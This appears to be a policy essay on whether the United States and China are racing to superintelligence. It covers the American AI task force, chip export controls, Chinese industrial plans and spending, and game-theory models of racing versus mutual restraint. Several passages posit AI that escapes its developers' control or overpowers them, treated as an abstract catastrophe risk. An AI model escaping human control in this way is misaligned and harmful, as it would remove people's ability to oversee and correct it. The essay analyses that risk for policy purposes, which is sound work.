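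The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. It discussed no new laws or rules. The Pentagon's representative is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter reportedly covers civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation, and raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security incidents.

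On 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date.

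A government that cared only about speed would hardly bother with auditors, though these commitments are voluntary and may not slow anyone down. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The arrangement also leaves the laboratories under private control. Officials want to be told about dangerous incidents, but they have not asked to choose the research programme, pool the companies' computers or classify their results.

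The Force's leaders do use the argument for racing when discussing a slowdown. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports an interview in which the Force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that the goal was to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly. He added that if America slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. Vinge made much the same claim in 1993, and neither he nor Kupor addressed what an adversary might do if it could slow down at the same time.

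In March 2026 the White House persuaded seven technology companies to sign a voluntary pledge to cover the cost of the power they need. For the sake of speed, it could have accepted higher household bills or paid for new power stations itself. The pledge may help construction, because angry voters can block a data centre, but it suggests that the White House still treats AI as something that has to be popular.

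### Chip controls as a way to keep a lead

Export controls are the best American evidence of a race, because they cost American companies money in order to slow a rival. Until 2022 Washington generally tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in important technologies. That September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. The next month the government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making them.

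Computing power suits this purpose because exporters can count chips, whereas people can take ideas abroad undetected. In the contest model, such controls raised A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. But they also give B a reason to build its own chip industry, so A's advantage may shrink over time. That will worry someone who expects AGI in three years less than someone who expects it in twenty.

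Washington has both tightened and loosened the controls. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay under the 2022 limits, and the government lowered the limits a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the new limits, then allowed them again a few months later. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take such loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. It would be odd to sell a rival the means of getting a decisive strategic advantage, at any price. The administration's defenders reply that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, an argument that makes sense if the contest will be long.

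In November 2026, a month after their paper, the administration moved in the other direction. The United States already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. But a Chinese company could still rent time on someone else's chips, for example in Malaysia. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the new rule as an attempt to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models.

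The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China or certain other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At typical efficiency, 750 H100s would take roughly two years to do the computation that went into training GPT-4. A company that stayed just under the threshold would therefore have far too little computing power to train a frontier model.

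Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the rule, since linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer. Exporters have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and a data centre's refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that somebody will pass them on.

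The rule still allows some trade. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will consider licence applications case by case, and the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend things to customers do not need a licence. The rule also formally abolished Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled chip exports to most of the world but was never enforced.

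The two policies are hard to explain with a single belief. Washington agreed, under conditions, to let Nvidia sell chips to China outright, then later restricted renting the same chips. Its officials may disagree, or it may want a lead but be willing to trade some of it for revenue and diplomatic advantage. In either case, it is not acting as if second place would be fatal.

### What China says it wants

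China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It aimed to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when the core AI industry's output was to exceed 1 trillion yuan. The plan showed an ambition to lead in AI when few governments had such an ambition, but the leadership it described was mostly in industry, science and public services.

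China's "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025, is about adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence in 2028 might see little point in the 2030 target. But the programme lists science first among its areas of work, ahead of industry and consumer goods, and calls for AI to speed up major discoveries. Chinese planners have noticed the possibility of automated research, even if they treat it as one use of AI among several.

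The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, take the same approach. They call for China to adopt AI throughout the economy and seize the "commanding heights" of its industrial use. They reserve the phrase "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in a list of core technologies such as chips, machine tools and basic software. China's leaders seem most alarmed about depending on foreign suppliers, and American export controls have given them good reason to be.

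Chinese official texts sometimes mention AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, called for attention to its development and risks. But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any modern chatbot. American readers who take it to mean a machine that matches people at everything may be making the same mistake as the foreign analyst who takes "Super Intelligence" literally.

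### Why Chinese spending is hard to count

The Chinese government publishes no total for its AI spending. Much of the money passes through investment funds that mix central, local and corporate capital, and a fund's announced size may be a target or a sum it will invest over many years. The third phase of the national chip fund, which began in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The chip fund is one of its main investors, so adding the two figures counts some money twice.

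China's local governments give companies vouchers for computing time, and cheap land and electricity. State banks lend on terms that a private bank might refuse, and state-owned telephone companies build data centres that serve both public and commercial customers. The defence budget includes military AI but has no useful breakdown, and the Pentagon has estimated that China's true military spending is 40 to 90 per cent higher than the official figure.

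Bank of America analysts tried to include more of this in their forecast of China's AI investment for 2025. They expected a total of 600 to 700 billion yuan, including about 400 billion from the government. The government's contribution would be roughly 0.3 per cent of Chinese GDP, or about six times what the chip fund would provide a year if it spent its capital evenly over five years.

| Public spending | Amount | Annual share of the country's GDP |
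|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, agency commitments | over $5 billion | 0.016% if spent in one year |
| US grants for chip factories | $39 billion | 0.03% if spread over five years |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
| China's third chip fund | 344 billion yuan | 0.05% if spread over five years |
| China's public AI investment, bank forecast for 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 0.3% |
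| Manhattan Project, peak year | – | 0.4% |

The figures in the last two rows are close but measure different things. The Manhattan Project had one purpose, whereas the Chinese figure includes ordinary data centres and equipment for many kinds of business, and is a single forecast based on uncertain assumptions. The comparison suggests that China relies more on public money than the United States does. That might reflect fear of a rival, but the Chinese state also paid for much of the country's railways, solar panels and electric cars.

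Exchange rates also make spending hard to compare. A yuan buys more of an engineer's time in China than the same money would in the United States, but it buys less computing power if a Chinese company has to smuggle its chips or rent them abroad.

### Is China racing?

Chinese companies compete with American ones, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to race along other lines of progress. A Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, also discusses the two countries' differing strategies. On this view, China may be trying hard to win in robots, cheap models or factory automation without making superintelligence a national goal.

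Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Leading Chinese laboratories have released the weights of strong models for anyone to use. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications.

American chip controls complicate this reading. A laboratory with too few chips to train the largest models will work on efficient ones whatever its government wants. If Chinese firms had as many chips as American ones, they might pursue AGI in the same way, and some of their leaders say they would like to. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. These are executives' ambitions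 rather than state policy, but the state could adopt them quickly.

In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe a state-backed programme to put AI into the factories, shops and administration of a large city, where it can learn from the physical world. They regard this as an alternative route to AGI, which they argue Americans are overlooking. If they are right, spending on adoption is part of the race, and the distinction that Brookings and Rendall rely on becomes less useful. But every city that installs AI would then look like a competitor for AGI, so the theory requires other evidence of the programme's purpose. The Wuhan researchers' stated interest in AGI provides some, although researchers often describe their projects more ambitiously than the officials who approve the funding.

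There are some signs of tighter state control. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials may have wanted to protect secrets, or feared that the Americans would arrest someone to use as a bargaining chip.

China's treatment of Nvidia is better evidence, because China gave something up. After the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They raised security concerns and wanted customers for Chinese chips. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would have let companies buy every chip they could get. China accepted slower progress in AI to build an independent industry later, which makes more sense if it expects the competition to last decades.

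None of this rules out a secret programme. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that a foreign intelligence service would have a fair chance of noticing a very large site, but not of finding out what its computers were doing. A government could also follow Mueller's suggestion and wait for the Americans to succeed before copying them, which from outside would look much like a lack of interest. The public evidence supports the view that China is trying hard to lead in AI as an industry, but it gives little support to the claim that Beijing has decided to race for superintelligence.

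### Other governments

Most other governments are buying capacity or influence instead of trying to be first. The European Union said in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, much of it private, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. Britain plans to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models. Gulf sovereign wealth funds can pay for projects that are huge relative to their countries' populations. Abu Dhabi is building a campus with American partners that could eventually use 5 gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia has set up a state-owned AI company, Humain. Both need American permission to import chips, so they are more like allies contributing money and sites than independent competitors. India's national AI mission has about $1.25 billion over five years, or less than 0.01 per cent of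 GDP a year, and concentrates on affordable computing and models for Indian languages.

### Who gains from calling it a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race is largely American. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the role of technology companies and their leaders, describing them as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues accept the argument. They write that some of those who tell the story probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat.

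The political scientist Jack Snyder described a similar process in *Myths of Empire* (1991). A group that would profit from an aggressive policy often knows more about the subject than the public does, so it can present its own interest as a response to a national danger. AI companies are well placed to do this because they know far more than legislators about what their systems can do, and they can cite a race as a reason to give them power stations, government contracts and fewer rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose to China if copyright law kept its developers from training on other people's work. In an essay of August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures that speed up innovation in America and slow its rivals.

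But the companies cite the same race to argue for different policies. Anthropic has argued for stricter chip controls so that America keeps its lead. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, has argued that controls help Chinese chipmakers and endanger that lead. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in November 2025 that China was going to win the race, then softened the remark. The companies' interests can explain why each of them talks about China, but they don't show which company is right.

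Defenders of the race story can cite officials who do not sell chips. In June 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that two days later Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China was wearing down the American lead. Banks called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one. These statements show what powerful Americans believe, or at least what they want voters to hear. They are weak evidence about China, since the officials may have learned the race story from the companies that Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises.

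The chip policies of both countries are harder to dismiss as talk. The United States has forbidden profitable chip sales to China, and China has told its own companies to do without useful chips. Governments rarely accept such losses unless the rivalry is real. But each would have reason to act this way even if AI were only as important as semiconductors or aircraft. So although the policies are good evidence that the two countries are competing over AI, they are weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

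The critics may be right about where the story came from and still be unable to stop its effects. A Chinese planner who reads the November 2026 rule learns that the United States is trying to keep Chinese companies from training their best models, even on rented computers in other countries. He has to plan for that whether the officials who wrote the rule feared superintelligence, worried about cyberattacks, or were repeating a lobbyist.

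## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Reassuring a rival can end a race in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters which game the AI race resembles. Abraham and colleagues built a small model that produces either game, depending on how the prize compares with the danger.

### RAND's model

Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. One of them is certain to get AGI first. As before, *A* is the value of being first and *B* the value of being second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

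If either country races, both suffer an expected loss *c* from the dangers of haste, such as AI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers. Because *c* is an expected loss, a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 400 both make it 4.

When both countries restrain, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that races alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Racing against a restrained rival therefore pays if

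(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*

which simplifies to

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the gain from racing. Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and a coordination game if it is smaller.

If a rival is already racing, a country that joins can expect a payoff of 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, and a country that holds back can expect *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*. The harm *c* is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and joining is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In this model, a country should never hold back alone, however great the danger.

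Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If *c* is 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| *c* = 1 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

If *c* is 4, it is a coordination game:

| *c* = 4 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
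| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

In the second table, a country does better by restraining if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to restrain. This threshold is the gain from racing divided by *c*, here 2.4/4. If *c* were 24, the threshold would be 10 per cent. If *c* were only slightly above 2.4, the game would still be a coordination game, but each country would have to be almost certain that the other would restrain.

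The gain from racing is as uncertain as the danger. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 2, the gain would be only 0.6, and even an expected loss of 1 from the danger would produce a coordination game. The same is true if racing barely improves a country's chances of coming first. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can therefore still deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because they think a lead is worth little or that rushing won't secure one.

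### If holding back makes the world safer

The loss *c* cancels out only because Abraham and colleagues subtract all of it as soon as one country races. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. Let *d* be the additional loss from a second racer. With the same numbers, a country whose rival is racing can expect 6 − *c* − *d* if it joins and 3.6 − *c* if it holds back. Joining is better only if *d* is below 2.4, so there are four possible games.

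| | Second racer adds less than 2.4 | Second racer adds more than 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer costs less than 2.4** | Prisoner's dilemma | Game of chicken |
| **First racer costs more than 2.4** | Coordination game | Restraint is always better |

If *c* is 1 and *d* is 4, a lone racer gets 7.4, the other country gets 2.6, and two racers get 1 each. This is a game of chicken, which Abraham and colleagues consider generally unrealistic for AGI. In their model, it could arise only under odd conditions, such as speed lowering a country's chance of being first. It is more plausible if the second racer adds most of the danger. A country racing alone might still have time to test its systems, while two in a close race might not.

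The size of *d* depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each racing programme has its own 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would lower both countries' payoffs by 20. One racer then creates an expected loss of 4, as in the coordination game above. With two racers the chance of disaster is 36 per cent, so the second adds an expected loss of 3.2. That is more than the 2.4 it gains by racing, so it should hold back whatever its rival does.

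Alternatively, the danger might come only from the AI that arrives first, and a restrained country's AI might be safe. A country that holds back against a racer then prevents disaster only in the 20 per cent of cases where it still wins. If a racing country's victory lowers each side's payoff by less than 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 3 and 12 it is a coordination game, and above 12 holding back is better whatever the other country does.

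Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and slowing down together are both stable, and when the danger is high, only slowing down together is. The players are profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

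### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They do not estimate how likely AI is to escape control.

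In RAND's terms, whatever makes *A* very large also makes *c* very large. A system able to overpower every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to outpace other states, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A rival that saw the system coming might go to war to stop it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, which in the American case could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

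In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, assuming their table lists the column player's payoff first. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

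In another of their examples, holding back requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build, because the risk is 10 per cent if it builds and 20 per cent if it holds back. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. Both examples are coordination games, but an agreement that could survive in the first might quickly collapse in the second.

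The second example also treats Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. But the physicist Arthur Compton, who had warned in 1942 of a German bomb, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He was discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and Washington thought that losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination, Washington should hold back even with a 20 per cent chance that China would build.

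Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker for a government that wants more than security. They quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A leader who shares that aim may prefer a lone victory to mutual restraint, and would then be tempted to race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also covers only superintelligence. They expect attempts to limit AI in general to fail, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

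Some writers see a coordination game even without such extreme stakes. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt in which the reward for cooperating is partly mutually profitable trade and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. These benefits make mutual restraint more valuable. In the table with *c* = 1, a trading relationship worth 1.5 to each country would remove the temptation to race if racing by either country would end it.

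### When a moratorium would pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

In one model of the race, a state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1 because extinction may be worse than victory is good. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses without a catastrophe gets 1 − *W*. The higher the technological uncertainty, *σ*, the less a state's speed affects who wins.

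Let *s* be 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a pause once *C* reaches

*W*/(2(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e<sup>−(1 − *s*)/*σ*</sup>) − 1

and it is the best reply even to a racing rival once *C* reaches

*sW*/(2(1 − *s*)) × (e<sup>(1 − *s*)/*σ*</sup> − 1) − 1

The table gives both thresholds for the three settings that Roussel and colleagues discuss.

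| | Racing is always better if *C* is below | Pausing is always better if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold Preemption and the region above the upper one Safe Harmony. In the region between them, Trust, each state pauses only if it expects the other to. Even if the winner takes everything, two equal states would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe were 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

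Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the stronger pauses and the weaker races. If the stronger state would win nine times out of ten at equal speed, and the other settings match the first row, Subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1 and 3.7. The stronger state has little to gain from racing, but the weaker one sees it as its only chance to win.

The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk, the lower threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so *σ* represents uncertainty about who will win. A government that doubts the technology will ever work might reason differently.

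The team argues that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up. The team's plain-language account, *The Selfish Moratorium*, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

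### How likely would disaster have to be?

People who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma often say that restraint would be rational only if the chance of disaster were very high. Hunter Ash, a commentator who wants AI progress to continue, argued this in 2026. He wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If one side builds it secretly and keeps it under control, he argued, the other has no way to retaliate. He concluded that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50 per cent.

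*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, answers him with a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A state that wins and keeps control gets 1, and the loser gets −1. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both sides lose *k*. A state whose rival holds back can expect (1 − *q*) − *qk* from building, so it prefers to hold back too if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*).

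Ash's 50 per cent is therefore correct only if disaster is as bad as victory is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the dividing line is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this line, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is sure to hold back.

How bad it is to lose does affect how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, and disaster is nine times as bad and has a 20 per cent chance, each state must be at least 44 per cent confident that the other will hold back. If defeat is three times as bad as victory is good, the figure rises to 62 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which is exactly the dividing line, a state is indifferent between racing and holding back even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. So Ash's fear of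 a secret programme is still a serious objection to an agreement, even though it does not make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Leaders who doubt the danger face a prisoner's dilemma, and none of these models implies otherwise. A president who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, but only 2 per cent likely, should race even if his rival holds back. The essay accepts this in a footnote but argues that most people with real influence are more worried than that, citing the heads of AI companies. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. But company heads do not decide national policy, and the US treasury secretary worries most about China getting ahead.

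Leaders may also value victory more than the essay's author assumes. One commenter suggested that superintelligence could let a ruler live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers were not taking this into account.

Mutual racing is stable in both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, so the fact that states or companies are racing doesn't show which game they are in. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes conditions in which firms race although they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that people can be racing even when going fast is not clearly good for them. Telling the games apart would require knowing what a state would do if it were sure its rival had stopped, and no government has been in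 that position.

### What restraint gives up

Restraint also means different things in these models. In RAND's model, two restrained countries still get AGI, only more safely, and they lose nothing from the delay. In the August essay, they get no superintelligence at all. People who expect AI to cure diseases or make everyone richer would object that this kind of restraint means giving up large benefits.

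Suppose again that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, but that mutual restraint is worth 0 because nobody builds the technology. A disaster is worth −90. If both sides race and the chance of disaster is *q*, each can expect 6(1 − *q*) − 90*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 6.25 per cent. Both sides then prefer a race to mutual restraint, which is called Deadlock, and neither would want an agreement to stop. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when *q* is between 6.25 and 10 per cent, and above 10 per cent it becomes a coordination game.

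*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a design with the same change from Deadlock to dilemma. In each round, both players earn 2 if they both choose unsafe development and 1 if they both choose safe development. If only one chooses unsafe development, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The payoffs from a single round give the players no reason to want joint restraint.

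Over the whole race, however, unsafe play brings a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do better by always playing safe, even though unsafe play still scores more in every round. A government that judges its AI policy by each year's results could make the same mistake.

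### When two states judge the danger differently

In the models so far, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to later work, but RAND's example is easy to extend to cover them. Suppose one country is worried and puts the harm from racing at 4, while the other is sceptical and puts it at 1. The table shows the payoffs as each country sees its own.

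| | Sceptical country restrains | Sceptical country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried country restrains** | 6, 6 | −0.4, 7.4 |
| **Worried country races** | 4.4, 2.6 | 2, 5 |

The sceptical country races whatever the other does. The worried country would hold back if the other did too, but it knows the other won't, so it also races. By its own estimate, it gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. One sceptical country is therefore enough to start a race, and a treaty would not help because that country would want to break it.

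But if the worried country thinks that joining the race would add more than 2.4 to the danger, it holds back even though its sceptical rival is racing, and the rival gets everything it hoped for. As in chicken, this gives a government a reason to look less worried than it is.

Two worried countries can also race because neither knows what the other believes. Suppose both put the cost at 4, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other is a sceptic. Since a sceptic always races, neither can be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back. Each needs 60 per cent confidence to hold back itself, so both race, even though each would have kept an agreement. Evidence of the other's fear could prevent this, but only if it is hard to fake. A sceptical country's leader could easily give a speech about loss of control, but would be much less likely to cancel a large training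 run, because that is a major sacrifice.

A worried government could instead try to convince a sceptical one that the danger is real, but a warning that superintelligence could overpower its makers also implies that it would have military value. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, has doubted that persuasion would lead to restraint, arguing in 2024 that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realize that economic and military predominance was at stake.

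In RAND's example, such a warning might double the sceptic's estimates of both the danger, from 1 to 2, and the advantage of being first, from 8 to 16. The gain from racing would then rise from 2.4 to 4.8, and the sceptic would still race. If the warning instead raised the estimate of the danger to 4 and didn't change the estimate of the advantage, the two countries would be in the same coordination game. Aschenbrenner's objection therefore holds unless the warning raises the sceptic's estimate of the danger by a larger factor than its estimate of the advantage. Evidence that a particular system had escaped its developers' control might do that. A demonstration of what the system could do on a battlefield would probably raise the estimate of the advantage more.

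## Does being ahead make a state more careful?

The best case for racing is that a lead can give a state time to make its AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his 2024 essays. He expected the greatest danger to come when AI begins to improve itself quickly, and he wanted a democracy to reach that point with time to spare. A state two years ahead can stop for half a year to fix a fault in its system and still finish first, but if a state only two months ahead did the same, its rival would overtake it. Aschenbrenner saw little hope of getting that time through a treaty, an idea he called "fanciful" in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes.

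The argument is stronger if AI can do safety research. A leading state could stop improving its system for six months and use AI researchers that work ten times as fast as people to check it. In that time, they could do safety work that would take people five years. They would get much less done if the work required long experiments or observing the system in everyday use.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied in *Against racing to AGI* that trying to build a lead makes the rival hurry. Suppose that without crash programmes the leader would reach AGI in 2036 and its rival in 2037. If a crash programme brings the leader's date forward to 2033 and the rival carries on as before, the lead grows to four years. But if the rival responds and finishes in 2034, the lead is still one year, and everyone has three fewer years to learn how to control AGI. Rendall and colleagues, including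 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, therefore want the United States to avoid provoking a race. The argument is weaker if the rival is already going as fast as it can.

Theft could also wipe out a lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that perfect security is impossible, and warn that the safety buffer often cited as a reason to develop AI quickly could be "completely absent". Even a leader with time to spare might not use it for safety.

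### How much safety a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how competing AI teams would choose between speed and safety. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

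A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a weak team can win by taking fewer safety precautions when *µ* is small.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability as well as its own, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can expect at most *s* − *Δ* from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. The follower gains from winning only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest level at which the follower won't try to win, or complete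 safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*.

If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A lead of 0.4 cuts that chance to 20 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 removes it. This supports Aschenbrenner, but it also supports his critics, because enmity matters as much as the lead. If a state doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but frightens its rival enough to double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety level stays at 0.5. It could have reached complete safety by keeping its original lead and halving the rival's enmity to 0.2.

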